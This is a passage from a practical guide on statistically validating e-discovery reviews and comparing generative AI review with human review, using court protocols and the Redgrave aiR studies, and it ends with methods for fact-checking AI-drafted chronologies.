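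| Richness | Documents to sample, worst case | Documents to sample if recall is near 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,540 | 984 |
| 10% | 3,850 | 2,460 |
| 5% | 7,700 | 4,920 |
| 2% | 19,250 | 12,300 |

Coding 12,300 documents at one minute each takes a lawyer 205 hours. Lawyers often sample about 385 documents instead, responsive or not, a mistake that Ahmadia and colleagues warn against. At 5% richness, such a sample contains only about 19 responsive documents, and the margin of error at 80% recall is about 18 percentage points. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest sampling 1,000 to 3,000 or more documents when richness is below 10%, but this is also rather low for measuring recall. Even at 10% richness, a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of about 8 points.

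Lawyers may have to accept a wide interval. In the article's example of a low-richness collection, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are responsive, and the review marks 8,500 documents as responsive. People code 1,500 of the 491,500 discarded documents and find 10 responsive ones, an elusion of 0.67%. The 95% interval for elusion runs from 0.35% to 1.2%, which puts the number of missed documents at about 3,290, with an interval from 1,720 to 5,900. If 10,000 documents are responsive, recall is about 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. With only ten missed documents in the sample, the interval is too wide for the lawyers to tell whether the review was good or poor.

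This calculation treats the total of 10,000 responsive documents as known, but that number is also estimated from a sample. If that sample had 30 responsive documents among 1,500, the true total could be from roughly 7,000 to 14,000. The lawyers can avoid relying on the total by sampling the 8,500 documents marked responsive. If about 79% of them are responsive, the review found about 6,700, and recall is 6,700 / (6,700 + missed). With the article's range for the missed documents, the interval for recall narrows to about 53% to 80%, ignoring the smaller uncertainty in the 79%.

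Parties can sometimes share the cost of a sample. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2025), plaintiffs suing the health insurer Cigna agreed that the company could use the same validation sample in their case and another. This is reasonable only if the plaintiffs in both cases asked for largely the same documents.

### When the sample contains no misses

Suppose the drug maker's lawyers code 300 discarded documents and find that none is responsive. This doesn't prove that elusion is zero. If the true elusion is e, the chance that a randomly chosen document isn't responsive is 1 − e, and the chance that n documents all aren't is (1 − e)ⁿ. The upper limit for elusion, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

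(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

e ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 documents without a miss, elusion is probably no higher than 1%, and after 150 it is probably no higher than 2%.

If elusion were 1% in the drug maker's discard set of 96,000, the review would have missed 960 documents. If it had found 3,000, recall would be about 76% at worst. In the low-richness collection, the same clean sample would be consistent with up to 4,915 missed documents and recall as low as 58%. A clean elusion test therefore doesn't establish high recall by itself. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2023 case, *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, in which an elusion test came into question after someone ran another search term on the discarded documents.

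### The Broiler Chicken protocol

Magistrate Judge Gilbert's *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) set the protocol for *In re Broiler Chicken*, a price-fixing case against chicken producers. Several later US protocols were modeled on it. The court had appointed Maura Grossman as special master, an expert who helps resolve disputes. She had already published studies of document review with Gordon Cormack.

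The order divides the reviewed documents into three strata and sets a sample size for each. The table below applies its method to the drug case, with invented results.

| Stratum | Size | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 4,000 | 500 | 375 | 3,000 |
| Read by a person and marked not responsive | 6,000 | 500 | 25 | 300 |
| Never read because the software ranked them low | 90,000 | 2,000 | 38 | 1,710 |

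Estimated recall is 3,000 / (3,000 + 300 + 1,710), or about 60%. The order doesn't require a confidence interval, but in this example the interval would be about 53% to 67%.

To keep the coding blind, the producing party mixes all 3,000 sampled documents into one batch, with no indication of where each came from or how it was previously coded. A lawyer who knows the case then codes the batch. The order allows this lawyer to have worked on the original review. This is a weakness because someone who misunderstood a request the first time may misunderstand it again.

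The other side receives a table listing each sampled document's stratum and new coding, along with copies of the responsive documents that the review missed, except privileged ones. The two sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they can't agree, the special master decides. Gilbert applied the same protocol to reviews in which people read every document, with samples of 500 documents marked responsive and 2,500 of the rest. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, lawyers rarely validate purely human reviews.

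The protocol measures only the review of documents left after the parties narrowed the collection with search terms and other filters. If the search terms kept 80% of the responsive documents and the review found 75% of those, the whole search found only 60%, but the test result would be 75%. The order reduces this risk by letting the requesting side ask that no search terms be applied to the emails of a limited number of people. A party that wants to measure the whole search has to draw its sample before applying the search terms.

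### Mistakes by the person who codes the sample

In a large discard set, a few coding mistakes can greatly distort the estimated recall, so a good review can get a fairly low figure. Suppose the drug maker's review found 3,000 responsive documents and missed only 500, a recall of 86%. The coder recognizes every responsive document but wrongly marks 1% of the other discarded documents as responsive. Scaled up to the discard set of 96,000, these mistakes add about 955 false misses, and the estimated recall falls to 67%.

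Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass to correct such mistakes. After coding the sample blind, the coder rechecks each document where their decision differs from the review's, this time seeing both decisions. The coder may change their mind but must log every change.

On a second look, the coder might decide that 12 of the 38 unread documents in the table above aren't responsive. That would raise the estimated recall from 60% to 67%. Some of the changes may be real corrections, but the coder works for the party under test and may also be deferring to the software. The second pass also covers only disagreements, so it can't correct errors that the coder and the review both made. The lawyers should report recall before and after the changes, and keep the log so that a judge can check them.

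### Reading the misses and testing again

The sample in the drug case contains 63 responsive documents that the review missed. The lawyers should read all of them, because recall doesn't measure how important a document is. If most are copies of emails that the other side already has, a recall of 60% may be less of a problem than it seems. Gilbert requires more review if the discarded documents still include a substantial number of responsive ones that are neither marginal nor duplicates.

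Suppose 9 of the 38 misses among the unread documents use the code name for liver damage. Each sampled document in that stratum represents 45 documents (90,000/2,000), so the discard set probably contains about 400 such emails. The lawyers can search for the code name, have reviewers label the results and retrain the model. If the misses have no common theme, the lawyers can read further down the ranking. If reviewers rejected the missed documents, they may need clearer instructions.

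The lawyers then test the repaired review on a new random sample. If they reused the old one, measured recall would rise partly because they had already corrected the documents in it. They should also keep the failed result on record. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that a production that failed a test, was repaired and then passed may be easier to defend than one that nobody tested.

### What the parties argued about in Insulin Pricing

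*In re Insulin Pricing Litigation* included a dispute over a TAR 2 review by Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes how Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh settled the details in April 2025.

Express Scripts wanted to test the review on a set that excluded documents already put through quality control. Such a set would not represent the whole collection, and a responsive document that a quality checker had wrongly rejected could never count as a miss. Singh found that the results could be "opaque and potentially unreliable" and ordered the *Broiler Chicken* method, with a sample drawn from all the documents subject to TAR.

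The plaintiffs also wanted the review to pause for testing once consecutive batches contained 10% or fewer responsive documents. Singh declined, leaving the stopping point to be decided as the review progressed. Express Scripts had to use all its reviewers' decisions for training during most of the review. It could switch to quality-checked decisions only after notifying the plaintiffs and getting either their consent or a ruling. Grossman had given an expert opinion against "cherry-picking" the training examples.

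Singh thought it too early to make Express Scripts reveal which stratum each missed document came from. The other side has good reason to want this information, because it suggests whether the software missed a document that no one read or a reviewer wrongly rejected it. The *Broiler Chicken* order requires disclosure of this information, but the parties in the Zelis case agreed that a producing party may withhold it.

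Some judges give the requesting side more control from the start. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs* (2026) reports that Judge Bates allowed TAR in one case only if the parties first agreed on a protocol.

### Whether a fixed recall target makes sense

Ahmadia and colleagues call it a misconception that a review is complete once recall reaches a fixed threshold such as 75% or 80%. They argue that a patent case over core technical documents may justify a higher target than a routine employment dispute. They add that recall is only an estimate and does not reflect the burden of false positives. A review with 95% recall and 10% precision selects nine irrelevant documents for every responsive one. They advise parties not to commit to a recall target before the review, or at least to agree on a way to change it.

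Requesting parties still have a strong reason to want a numerical minimum, because producing parties benefit from stopping the review early and, without a minimum, can defend almost any result as proportionate. A flexible standard suits producing parties, who are among Relativity's customers.

Court protocols often give a recall figure but leave room for judgment. Gilbert describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but not the sole indicator of one, and says a somewhat lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the review is inadequate. In *Insulin Pricing*, Singh accepted a commitment to aim for 70% or higher. The protocol in the *Joint Progress Report* is stricter. A recall of 70% creates a presumption that the review is valid. A lower result requires more review and another test, unless the party reasonably believes it can't reach 70% with proportionate effort, in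 which case the parties discuss alternatives.

A party could meet any recall target by marking every document responsive, so a recall target also needs a precision requirement. The Zelis parties included one for TAR 1, where training continues until the model reaches 70% recall and at least 60% precision.

A review can also pass by chance. Suppose its true recall is 67% and the test has a margin of error of 7 points. The estimate will reach the 70% needed to pass about one time in five. If the party tests three times without improving the review, it has nearly an even chance of passing at least once. The protocol should therefore require the party to make real repairs between tests and disclose every result. Even then, a minimum recall is more useful for showing that a review needs more work than for proving that it is finished.

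### Testing a language model's instructions

Generative AI review needs no training set, so lawyers can test their instructions before paying for the full run. In TAR 2, they learn how good the model is only after reviewers have coded many documents. Ahmadia and colleagues describe three phases for generative AI review. Lawyers refine the instructions on a small, varied set of documents, test them on a random sample from the collection, and, if the results meet the plan, apply them to everything.

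The lawyers must not use the test documents to refine the instructions. Suppose a lawyer tries twenty versions on the same sample, which contains 50 responsive documents, and each version has a true recall of 75%. If the results varied independently, the best version would score about 86% on average through luck alone. Similar versions inflate the score less, but it is still too high. For the same reason, the person who writes the instructions shouldn't code the test documents or learn what they contain. If the instructions fail and the lawyer studies the errors to improve them, the next test needs new documents.

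According to Ahmadia and colleagues, about 1,000 documents are typically enough for this test if the collection is rich enough. But at a richness of 5%, 1,000 documents contain only about 50 responsive ones, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points at 80% recall. A test of that size can reveal bad instructions but can't distinguish 75% recall from 80%.

A language model may also label the same document differently on a second run. Providers can reduce this variation with greedy decoding, which makes the model choose its most likely output at each step instead of picking partly at random. Ahmadia and colleagues write that models with this setting label documents more consistently than human review teams do, but they cite no study for the comparison. The lawyers can measure the variation by running a few hundred documents twice and counting the labels that change. For the final test,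 they should use the labels that decided what the other side received, not labels from a new run.

Reviewers need to run a new test if the model is updated halfway through the run or a large batch of new material is added. A test at the end is useful even if neither happens, because people often change some of the model's labels during quality control.

The model's written explanations can help the lawyers find mistakes, such as a correct label based on a false fact. They can't replace the sample, because an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and a fluent one can make a reviewer too trusting. In a case study that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, generative AI did well on issues that required a close reading of the content but worse on rules with several conditions, such as a requirement that a document name a certain company and also discuss a certain topic, so those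 rules may be a good place to look for errors.

Protocols written for TAR may not cover a model that works from instructions. The protocol in the *Joint Progress Report* defines TAR as software that learns from reviewers' coding decisions, which doesn't clearly include such a model. Boscolo, Harmon and Rogers, who work for a law firm that represents plaintiffs, argue in *TAR and Feather Them* (2026) that the same validation should apply, with people sampling the documents that the model didn't select. They also want parties to disclose their instructions, because a faulty instruction can spoil a review in the same way that miscoded training examples can.

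Ahmadia and colleagues object that instructions may reveal a lawyer's analysis of the case, which work-product protection can cover. A blind sample partly resolves this conflict because the drug maker can show how many documents its review missed without revealing the instructions. But if the missed documents share a theme, the patients' lawyers will have a stronger argument for seeing the instruction that caused the error.

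## Choosing between AI review and human review

The drug maker's lawyers could have a language model classify their 100,000 documents, or pay a team to read the ones that software ranks highest. In June 2026 Redgrave LLP, a US law firm that specializes in electronic evidence, published a comparison of these two methods on documents about drug marketing.

### The Redgrave study

The firm used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated, or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a mention of opioids or sales was not enough. This made the test difficult, but the test didn't measure how well either method detects violations, because an email showing that a sales representative had followed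 the rules was also responsive.

For the AI review, a lawyer wrote instructions for Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR for Review, which labeled every document. For the managed review, 24 contract lawyers used Relativity's active learning software, a form of TAR 2. They read 34,409 documents in the order the software set, and only documents they marked responsive counted as found. Cimplifi, the company that supplied this team, reports in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers didn't know they were part of a study.

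An expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and found that 73 were responsive. The counts in the first three rows below are reconstructed from the published percentages.

| | AI review | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled documents marked responsive | 224 | 120 |
| Of these, responsive according to the expert | 64 | 47 |
| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
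| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 88% (78% to 94%) | 64% (52% to 75%) |
| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 29% (23% to 35%) | 39% (30% to 48%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The intervals come from Cormack and Grossman, who reanalyzed the study with data Redgrave gave them. The two recall intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

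The AI review found 17 more responsive documents in the sample but also selected 87 more irrelevant ones. Across the whole collection, that would be about 770 more responsive documents and 3,900 more irrelevant ones. Keeling argues that this trade is often worthwhile when a missed document could change the case. It is less attractive if lawyers have to check every selected document for privilege.

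### How a review with 64% recall passed its own test

By their own quality check, the contract lawyers had found 100% of the responsive documents. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the team sampled the documents it had set aside, which is standard for active learning, but this check can't detect responsive documents that a reviewer has read and wrongly rejected. The software also trains on those rejected documents, so the mistakes may push similar documents down the ranking.

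According to Cormack and Grossman's figures, the software had selected 97% of the documents in the sample that the expert considered responsive, or about 71 of 73. Reviewers then rejected about 24 of those 71. Only about two of the 73 were in the part of the collection that the software hadn't selected, so a sample from that part could easily contain no responsive documents.

The check therefore measured only the software's ranking, not the reviewers' decisions. Cameron concludes that validation has to cover people and machine together, as the *Broiler Chicken* protocol does. ACEDS, an association for discovery specialists, also warns that people who code a validation sample may be biased if they know that the review has already rejected every document in it.

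### How often human reviewers disagree

The 64% figure is based on the assumption that the expert's answers are correct, but people often disagree about which documents are responsive. Researchers measure agreement between two reviewers by overlap, which is the number of documents both marked responsive divided by the number at least one marked responsive. In the Redgrave study, the overlap between the expert and the contract lawyers was only 32%.

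Professional reviewers often disagree about the same documents. Cormack and Grossman list earlier studies in which the overlap between reviewers was between 16% and 35%. The lowest figures came from a 2010 study in which two new teams reviewed documents that a company had already reviewed for the US Justice Department. When a state archivist judged the same records at different times, even the archivist's own two sets of judgments overlapped by only 60% to 81%, depending on the question.

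In 2000, Ellen Voorhees suggested 65% recall and 65% precision as a practical upper bound for search systems, because people agreed with one another about relevance at only about that level. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, cite studies in which technology-assisted review (TAR) methods did considerably better. Disagreement between reviewers therefore doesn't set a hard limit on recall, but it makes a human team's recall of 64% unsurprising.

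The expert rejected 61% of the documents the contract lawyers called responsive, so they were not simply stricter than he was. This suggests that he and they understood the legal test differently. The lawyer who wrote the AI's instructions may have understood it more as the expert did. If so, part of the 24-point gap in recall reflects how well each side understood the assignment. Better training might have narrowed the gap. The study included only one team and one set of instructions, so it can't separate this effect from the effect of the technology.

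### Comparing the methods under the same rule

In the managed review, a document had to pass both the software and a contract lawyer, while in the AI review it had to pass only the software. Cormack and Grossman argue that this makes the headline comparison of 88% with 64% unfair, and recalculated recall with the same rule for both tools.

| Who makes the final decision | Recall with aiR | Recall with active learning |
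|---|---|---|
| A contract lawyer | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97% |

The bottom right figure, 97% recall, is less impressive than it looks because the active learning software selected 34,409 documents to reach it. That is about three-quarters of the collection and implies a precision of only about 9%. Cormack and Grossman themselves say that selecting this many would probably be disproportionate. The recall of aiR falls from 88% to 59.5% if the same contract lawyers can reject its selections. This finding is more useful because it shows that the software wasn't the main reason for the managed review's low recall.

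Cormack and Grossman also tested S-CAL, a machine-learning method they had developed, by training it on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions. It roughly matched aiR's recall and precision. S-CAL's overlap with the expert was 36%, slightly higher than the contract lawyers', perhaps because a model trained on many decisions smooths out individual mistakes. But aiR had the highest overlap, 42%, when they counted only the documents it rated clearly responsive.

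This reanalysis is good evidence that older methods can still compete with generative AI, but weaker evidence that S-CAL is better, because S-CAL's inventors ran it on a collection that others had already reviewed. The result also comes from only one collection, a small and non-random part of an archive of 1.4 million documents. The opioid lawsuits were widely publicized, so results from this archive may not apply to a less publicized case.

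### What the 18 hours leave out

Relativity advertises a 98% reduction, from 1,123 hours to 18. The two figures cover different amounts of work, because the contract lawyers read the documents they selected and nobody had to read the AI's selections.

If the 1,123 hours cover the 34,409 documents that the team read in ranked order, the lawyers averaged about 31 documents an hour. The AI marked roughly 10,000 documents in the whole collection. Reading all of them at that pace would take about 330 hours and bring the total to nearly 350, still 69% less than the managed review. Coding S-CAL's 2,000 training documents at the same pace would take about 65 hours, plus the time to read whatever it selects.

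The price of the software is harder to compare. Cormack and Grossman report that Relativity's subscription includes an allowance of AI use and that the company charges for use above it, but would not tell them the size of the allowance or the extra charge. A law firm should get a written quote for its own document collection before calculating any savings.

### When the expert changed his mind

After the blind coding, Redgrave's expert reexamined 151 documents that he had marked not responsive and the AI had marked responsive. This time he could read the AI's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed ten documents to responsive and six to borderline, and kept his original answer for the other 135.

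If the ten changes were correct, the sample contained 83 responsive documents instead of 73. The AI found 74 of them, so its recall rises from 88% to 89% and its precision from 29% to 33%. The managed review's recall would fall from 64% to 57% if the contract lawyers had found none of the ten documents, and rise to 69% if they had found all ten. Also counting the six borderline documents as responsive would raise the AI's recall to 90% and its precision to 36%.

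The AI's recall could only rise in this exercise, because the expert reconsidered only documents that the AI had selected. He didn't reconsider the nine responsive documents the AI had missed, or the roughly 767 documents that he and the AI had both rejected. If 1% of those 767 were responsive, the AI would have missed about eight more documents, and its recall would drop to about 81%.

Keeling interprets the ten changes as cases where the AI helped the expert find responsive documents he had missed. He points out that the expert usually stood by his decision, which suggests that the expert wasn't just deferring to the software. On this reading, lawyers should use the AI's reasons as a second check on human coding.

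Cameron objects that no second expert judged whether the ten changes were right. The AI's reasons may have been correct or merely convincing. Nobody tested whether the AI could also have talked the expert out of a correct "responsive" label. Cameron calls the result a case of automation bias, but his own argument doesn't support that, because if the study can't distinguish persuasion from correction, it can't show that persuasion occurred.

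A third possibility is that an expert changes some answers on a second reading even without help from AI, as the archivist's inconsistent judgments suggest.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would choose documents on which the expert and the AI agreed as well as documents on which they disagreed in either direction. They would then randomly assign each document to one of three conditions:

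- The expert rereads the document without any AI output.
- The expert rereads it with the AI's actual label and reasons.
- The expert rereads it with equally fluent reasons for the opposite label.

A panel of other experts would decide the correct answers without seeing the AI's output or the first expert's coding. Cameron asks for an independent expert and a test in both directions, and having the first expert reread without AI would supply the missing baseline. If the AI corrects mistakes, its actual reasons should fix more wrong answers than rereading alone, and misleading reasons should rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the expert follows good and bad reasons equally often, he is responding to how convincing they sound.

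Such a test would need more documents than Redgrave's. The expert changed about 7% of the 151 documents to responsive. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from 3%, researchers would need roughly 550 documents in each condition.

### A second study with higher precision

Redgrave lawyers also tested aiR on a closed case in which a client had answered a regulator's subpoena. An early draft of *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reported a recall of 89%. The version in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026) reports a recall of 83.9% and a precision of 84.7%.

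The tool processed a sample of 1,600 emails and attachments in about 35 minutes. It labeled 554 documents "relevant" and 368 "borderline." Two lawyers who had led the original review split the sample between them and decided which documents were truly responsive.

| | Documents selected | Responsive documents found (of 559) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 554 | 469 | 83.9% | 84.7% |
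| Relevant and borderline | 922 | 538 | 96.2% | 58.4% |

Richness, the share of documents that are responsive, explains part of the difference from the Mallinckrodt results. It was about 35% in this sample and 7.3% in the Mallinckrodt sample. At a richness of 7.3%, aiR's precision would have been about 45% instead of 85% if its recall and the share of irrelevant documents it wrongly selected had stayed the same. High precision is still possible at low richness. Cormack and Grossman cite TAR tests from 2009 in which precision was between 67% and 88% even though at most 1.5% of the documents were responsive.

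The answers treated as correct are less reliable than in the Mallinckrodt study. The two lawyers who judged the documents had helped refine the AI's instructions. The article says they were told not to defer to the AI or to the earlier coding, but it doesn't say that either was hidden from them. Only one lawyer judged each document, so nobody could measure how often the two would have disagreed. The article says the AI found about as many responsive documents as the original reviewers, but it doesn't report those reviewers' recall.

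The tool ran on a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so its accuracy figures are out of date. Some of its other limits came from its input, which was the text extracted from one document at a time, without the date field or attachments. When the lawyers asked for documents on an issue limited to 2023, it also selected documents from other years, and precision fell to 18%. It also couldn't detect which boxes were ticked on a checklist. The lawyers excluded about 6% of the collection beforehand because those files had no text, too little or too much, so the recall figure doesn't cover them.

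### Who has an interest in the results

Keeling calls the Mallinckrodt study independent, but his summary appeared on Relativity's blog. Relativity also distributes the study through its page *Putting Gen AI to the Test*. Cimplifi describes itself as a neutral participant, although it sells AI-assisted review. eDiscovery Today's *5 Lessons from an Independent Study of aiR for Review* (2026) repeats the favorable findings and discloses that Relativity sponsors the site.

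Other tests of aiR have similar ties. *Beyond the Bar* reports 96% recall and 60% precision from a test that Relativity ran with Redgrave Data, a company that shares the law firm's name. HaystackID (2025) calls its own tests independent, but it sells AI services to lawyers.

These ties don't make the numbers wrong. Redgrave reported the lower precision and, according to Cameron, counted close calls against the AI. It also gave its data to two researchers who later criticized its conclusions. But it keeps its instructions for the AI confidential, so nobody outside the firm can repeat the AI review exactly or see how much its success depended on the wording of those instructions.

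### When to use people, AI or both

US lawyers have some freedom to choose between AI review and human review on their merits. According to DLA Piper (2026), the court in *Schulte* described aiR as "a form of technology-assisted review," a category that courts have accepted for more than a decade.

For a few hundred documents, people can read everything. At the pace of Redgrave's contract lawyers, they could read about 550 documents in the 18 hours spent on the AI review. People should also read files whose meaning isn't in the extracted text, such as checklists, handwritten notes and spreadsheets that make sense only with a cover page. If only the date is missing, it is cheaper to filter the documents by date before the model classifies them.

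A language model is the better choice for the first review of a large collection of ordinary emails when time is short and missed documents would do more harm than extra ones. If the lawyers have reviewers they trust but can't afford to have them read everything, a model like S-CAL may do as well as a language model. It also lets the lawyers choose how much precision to give up for more recall, whereas Cormack and Grossman found only two workable settings for aiR.

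Combining human and AI review works best when people read the documents the software is unsure about. In the subpoena study, lawyers could have accepted the 554 "relevant" documents and read only the 368 borderline ones, which would have taken about 12 hours at the contract lawyers' pace. If they had judged those correctly, the review would have reached 96% recall and 86% precision. Having less experienced reviewers recheck everything the AI selects is riskier, since doing so would have reduced aiR's recall to 59.5% on the Mallinckrodt documents.

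When a single missed document could decide the case, lawyers can run both reviews separately and keep everything that either one selects. On the Mallinckrodt sample, this would have found roughly 92% of the responsive documents, only slightly more than the AI alone. That gain would rarely justify another 1,123 hours of reading. A cheaper option is to run the AI over documents that people have already rejected and send the disagreements to an expert, who should code them before seeing the AI's reasons.

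The drug maker's lawyers can try the methods on a sample of their own documents before committing to one. Emory (2025) designed such a test in *Case Study* to find out where aiR performs well and how to combine it with other methods. The lawyers should have their expert and several contract lawyers code the same sample. If these reviewers disagree as often as Redgrave's did, a clearer definition of a responsive document will probably help the drug maker more than different software.

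## Checking summaries, chronologies and transcripts

After the drug maker hands over its documents, the firm uses a language model to turn them into a chronology. Someone then has to decide whether the chronology is accurate enough to use, and the measures that worked for labels are of little help.

### Why recall and precision don't carry over

To calculate recall and precision, a reviewer needs to know whether each sampled document is responsive. A chronology has no single correct version to check against, because two careful lawyers would choose different events and describe them differently, and both chronologies could be sound. An entry can also be partly right, for example if it gives the correct date and sender but describes a question as an order.

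A list of expected facts provides a partial check on a summary. The Gavel benchmark scored summaries of legal cases by how many such facts they contained, and a firm could use a similar list to compare drafting tools on an old case. In a new case, someone would first have to read the documents and decide which facts matter, which is most of the work the model was meant to save.

Citations don't solve the problem either. Cameron relays Maura Grossman's point that a citation shows the software looked at the right document, but not that it interpreted it correctly. Legal research tools that retrieve sources before they write still make such mistakes. In a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), these tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The tools have changed since, so those figures are useful mainly as a warning about the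 method.

### Whether generated text needs its own framework

At the Legalweek conference in 2026, a mock judge accepted a generative AI review because of its recall and precision. In *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, Cameron objected that these figures measure retrieval, not interpretation. They don't show whether the summaries were faithful, whether the software grouped the documents sensibly, or whether its early choices, such as which witnesses looked important, kept anything from reaching a person.

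Cameron proposed different rules for different uses of AI. Tools that work within TAR could keep the existing tests, while research, argument and strategy would fall under a lawyer's ordinary professional duties. If generative AI decides which documents are discoverable or privileged, lawyers would have to follow the TAR rules, read every document themselves, or prove that the AI is at least as accurate and reliable as TAR had to be before courts accepted it. He thought this proof did not yet exist for most systems in use, and he wanted the kind of blind, independent testing that Grossman, Cormack and others had insisted on for TAR.

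These three options concern which documents to hand over, so they don't provide a test for a chronology. Cameron takes up that problem in Legal IT Insider's *From TAR TO HAR Report* (March 2026), where he calls the newer kind of work "human AI-assisted review" (HAR). He argues that lawyers who rely only on the TAR framework for HAR are likely to cause a major discovery failure and face sanctions, and he proposes an alternative framework. In June he wrote that a forthcoming law review article would address how to validate interpretive work.

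Other specialists think the established process is enough. Emory, Pickens and Louis (2024), in *TAR 1 Reference Model*, compare the TAR process to a vehicle that can take different engines, with the software as the engine. A language model fits this process because it can answer yes or no about each document, so lawyers can compare its answers with a control set as they do in TAR 1.

A federal magistrate judge took a similar view in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* in June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that she applied the same disclosure duty to LinkedIn's generative AI review as to older forms of TAR. She also declined to make LinkedIn reveal its elusion estimates, partly because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what it produced.

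The case for TAR methods covers only labels, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Emory and colleagues limit their article to tagging and classify summarization as a separate use. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* lists the AI's written output among the questions that *Schulte* left open. According to Morgan Lewis' *Ground Truth* (2026), practitioners apply TAR validation to document review, while professional responsibility standards guide more interpretive output.

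The remaining disagreement is over whether a lawyer's general duty to check is enough for a chronology. It is reasonable to argue that it is, because junior lawyers wrote chronologies long before AI, nobody published their error rates, and a supervising lawyer answered for the result. But the general duty doesn't define a good check, so a lawyer who skims the draft and one who opens every exhibit can both believe they have done enough.

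Even with a new framework, the firm couldn't use a benchmark score from other cases, however high, to identify a false sentence in its own chronology. Somebody has to compare the chronology with the documents, so the firm needs a written procedure for doing so whether or not the profession agrees on a wider standard.

### Checking one claim at a time

The checker first splits the text into single factual claims. "On March 4 the safety team told the sales director about 14 cases of liver damage" contains at least four claims, because the date, the sender, the recipient and the number could each be wrong. If the source is an email, the recipient may appear only in the header, in which case the body alone can't support the whole sentence.

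Some sentences don't need this check. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, suggest checking a statement if the reader would plausibly act differently depending on whether it is true. They developed this rule for legal advice, but it also works for facts. Under it, almost everything in a chronology needs checking, apart from headings and background definitions.

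The checker then ties each claim to a passage, with a page or line number, and answers four questions:

1. Does the source exist? The checker opens it in the firm's own database instead of relying on an excerpt that the model supplied.
2. Is the quotation exact? Software can search for the words, but a person should look at the page if the search fails, because a scanning error can prevent a match.
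3. Does the passage support the claim? It may support the whole claim, support only part of it, or merely discuss the same subject.
4. Does the context change the meaning? The checker reads the rest of the thread, the attachments and any later version.

Here is an invented draft from the drug case, with the results of the check.

| Entry | Draft text | Cited document | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|---|
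| 1 | March 4: The safety team tells the sales director about 14 cases of liver damage. | DM-0031870 | Correct. The memo gives the number, and its header gives the date, sender and recipient. |
| 2 | March 11: The medical director warns the sales director in writing. | DM-0032991 | No document has this number. |
| 3 | March 18: The sales director writes that representatives "must not mention" liver damage. | DM-0033406 | The email reads "need not mention." |
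| 4 | March 25: The company removes the liver warning from the sales script. | DM-0034120 | A manager proposes removing it. The email doesn't show that anyone did. |
| 5 | April 2: A regional manager tells representatives to "skip the liver slide." | DM-0035008 | The quotation is exact, but the thread is about a presentation on another drug. |

For entry 2, the checker should search for the warning before deleting the entry, because the model may have attached the wrong number to a real email. In entry 3, one changed word turns permission to leave something out into an order to conceal it. The firm can keep entry 4 if it narrows the claim to "A manager proposes removing the liver warning." This kind of partial support was common in a small set of answers that Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote to test their method.

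Entry 5 is the most dangerous because it passes the first three questions. Taranukhin and Shwartz give a legal example of the same error. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. One paragraph of a real appeals rule gives 30 days, but another gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A checker who read only the cited paragraph would approve the wrong deadline.

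The checker records the passage, the answer to each question and a label such as "direct support," "partial support" or "contradiction." Taranukhin and Shwartz also use these labels, which give the lawyer more information than a tick. An entry with partial support needs new wording, while a contradicted entry may require the firm to rethink its case.

### Searching for what the chronology leaves out

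A chronology can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is correct. Suppose the drug maker's compliance officer emailed all representatives on April 9, telling them to read the liver warning aloud to every doctor, and the draft chronology leaves out that email. Checking the draft's claims would not reveal the omission.

The firm therefore needs a separate search for contrary evidence, like the second search police should run for evidence that helps a suspect. If the firm alleges that the company hid the liver damage, contrary evidence would include a later script with the warning restored, a training slide about the warning or a complaint that a representative had left it out. Someone who didn't prepare the draft searches the whole collection for each of these.

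It also helps to read what the main people wrote in the weeks around each event, and to compare the documents the chronology cites with those reviewers marked as important. If it leaves out an important document, somebody should be able to explain why. A colleague can then read the draft as the drug maker's lawyer would and list what is missing.

No search can guarantee that nothing is missing, so the firm should record what it looked for and where. Finding the April 9 email doesn't necessarily defeat the patients' case, but the firm may have to limit its allegation to the period before that date. The firm is much better off learning this before it files the motion, since the drug maker already has the email.

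### Why a sample isn't enough for text that will be filed

Checking every entry is slow, and lawyers who are used to sampling labels may want to sample a chronology too. Suppose it has 120 entries, each with a single claim, and every claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that the chronology contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 91%

A random sample of 30 entries contains no error with probability:

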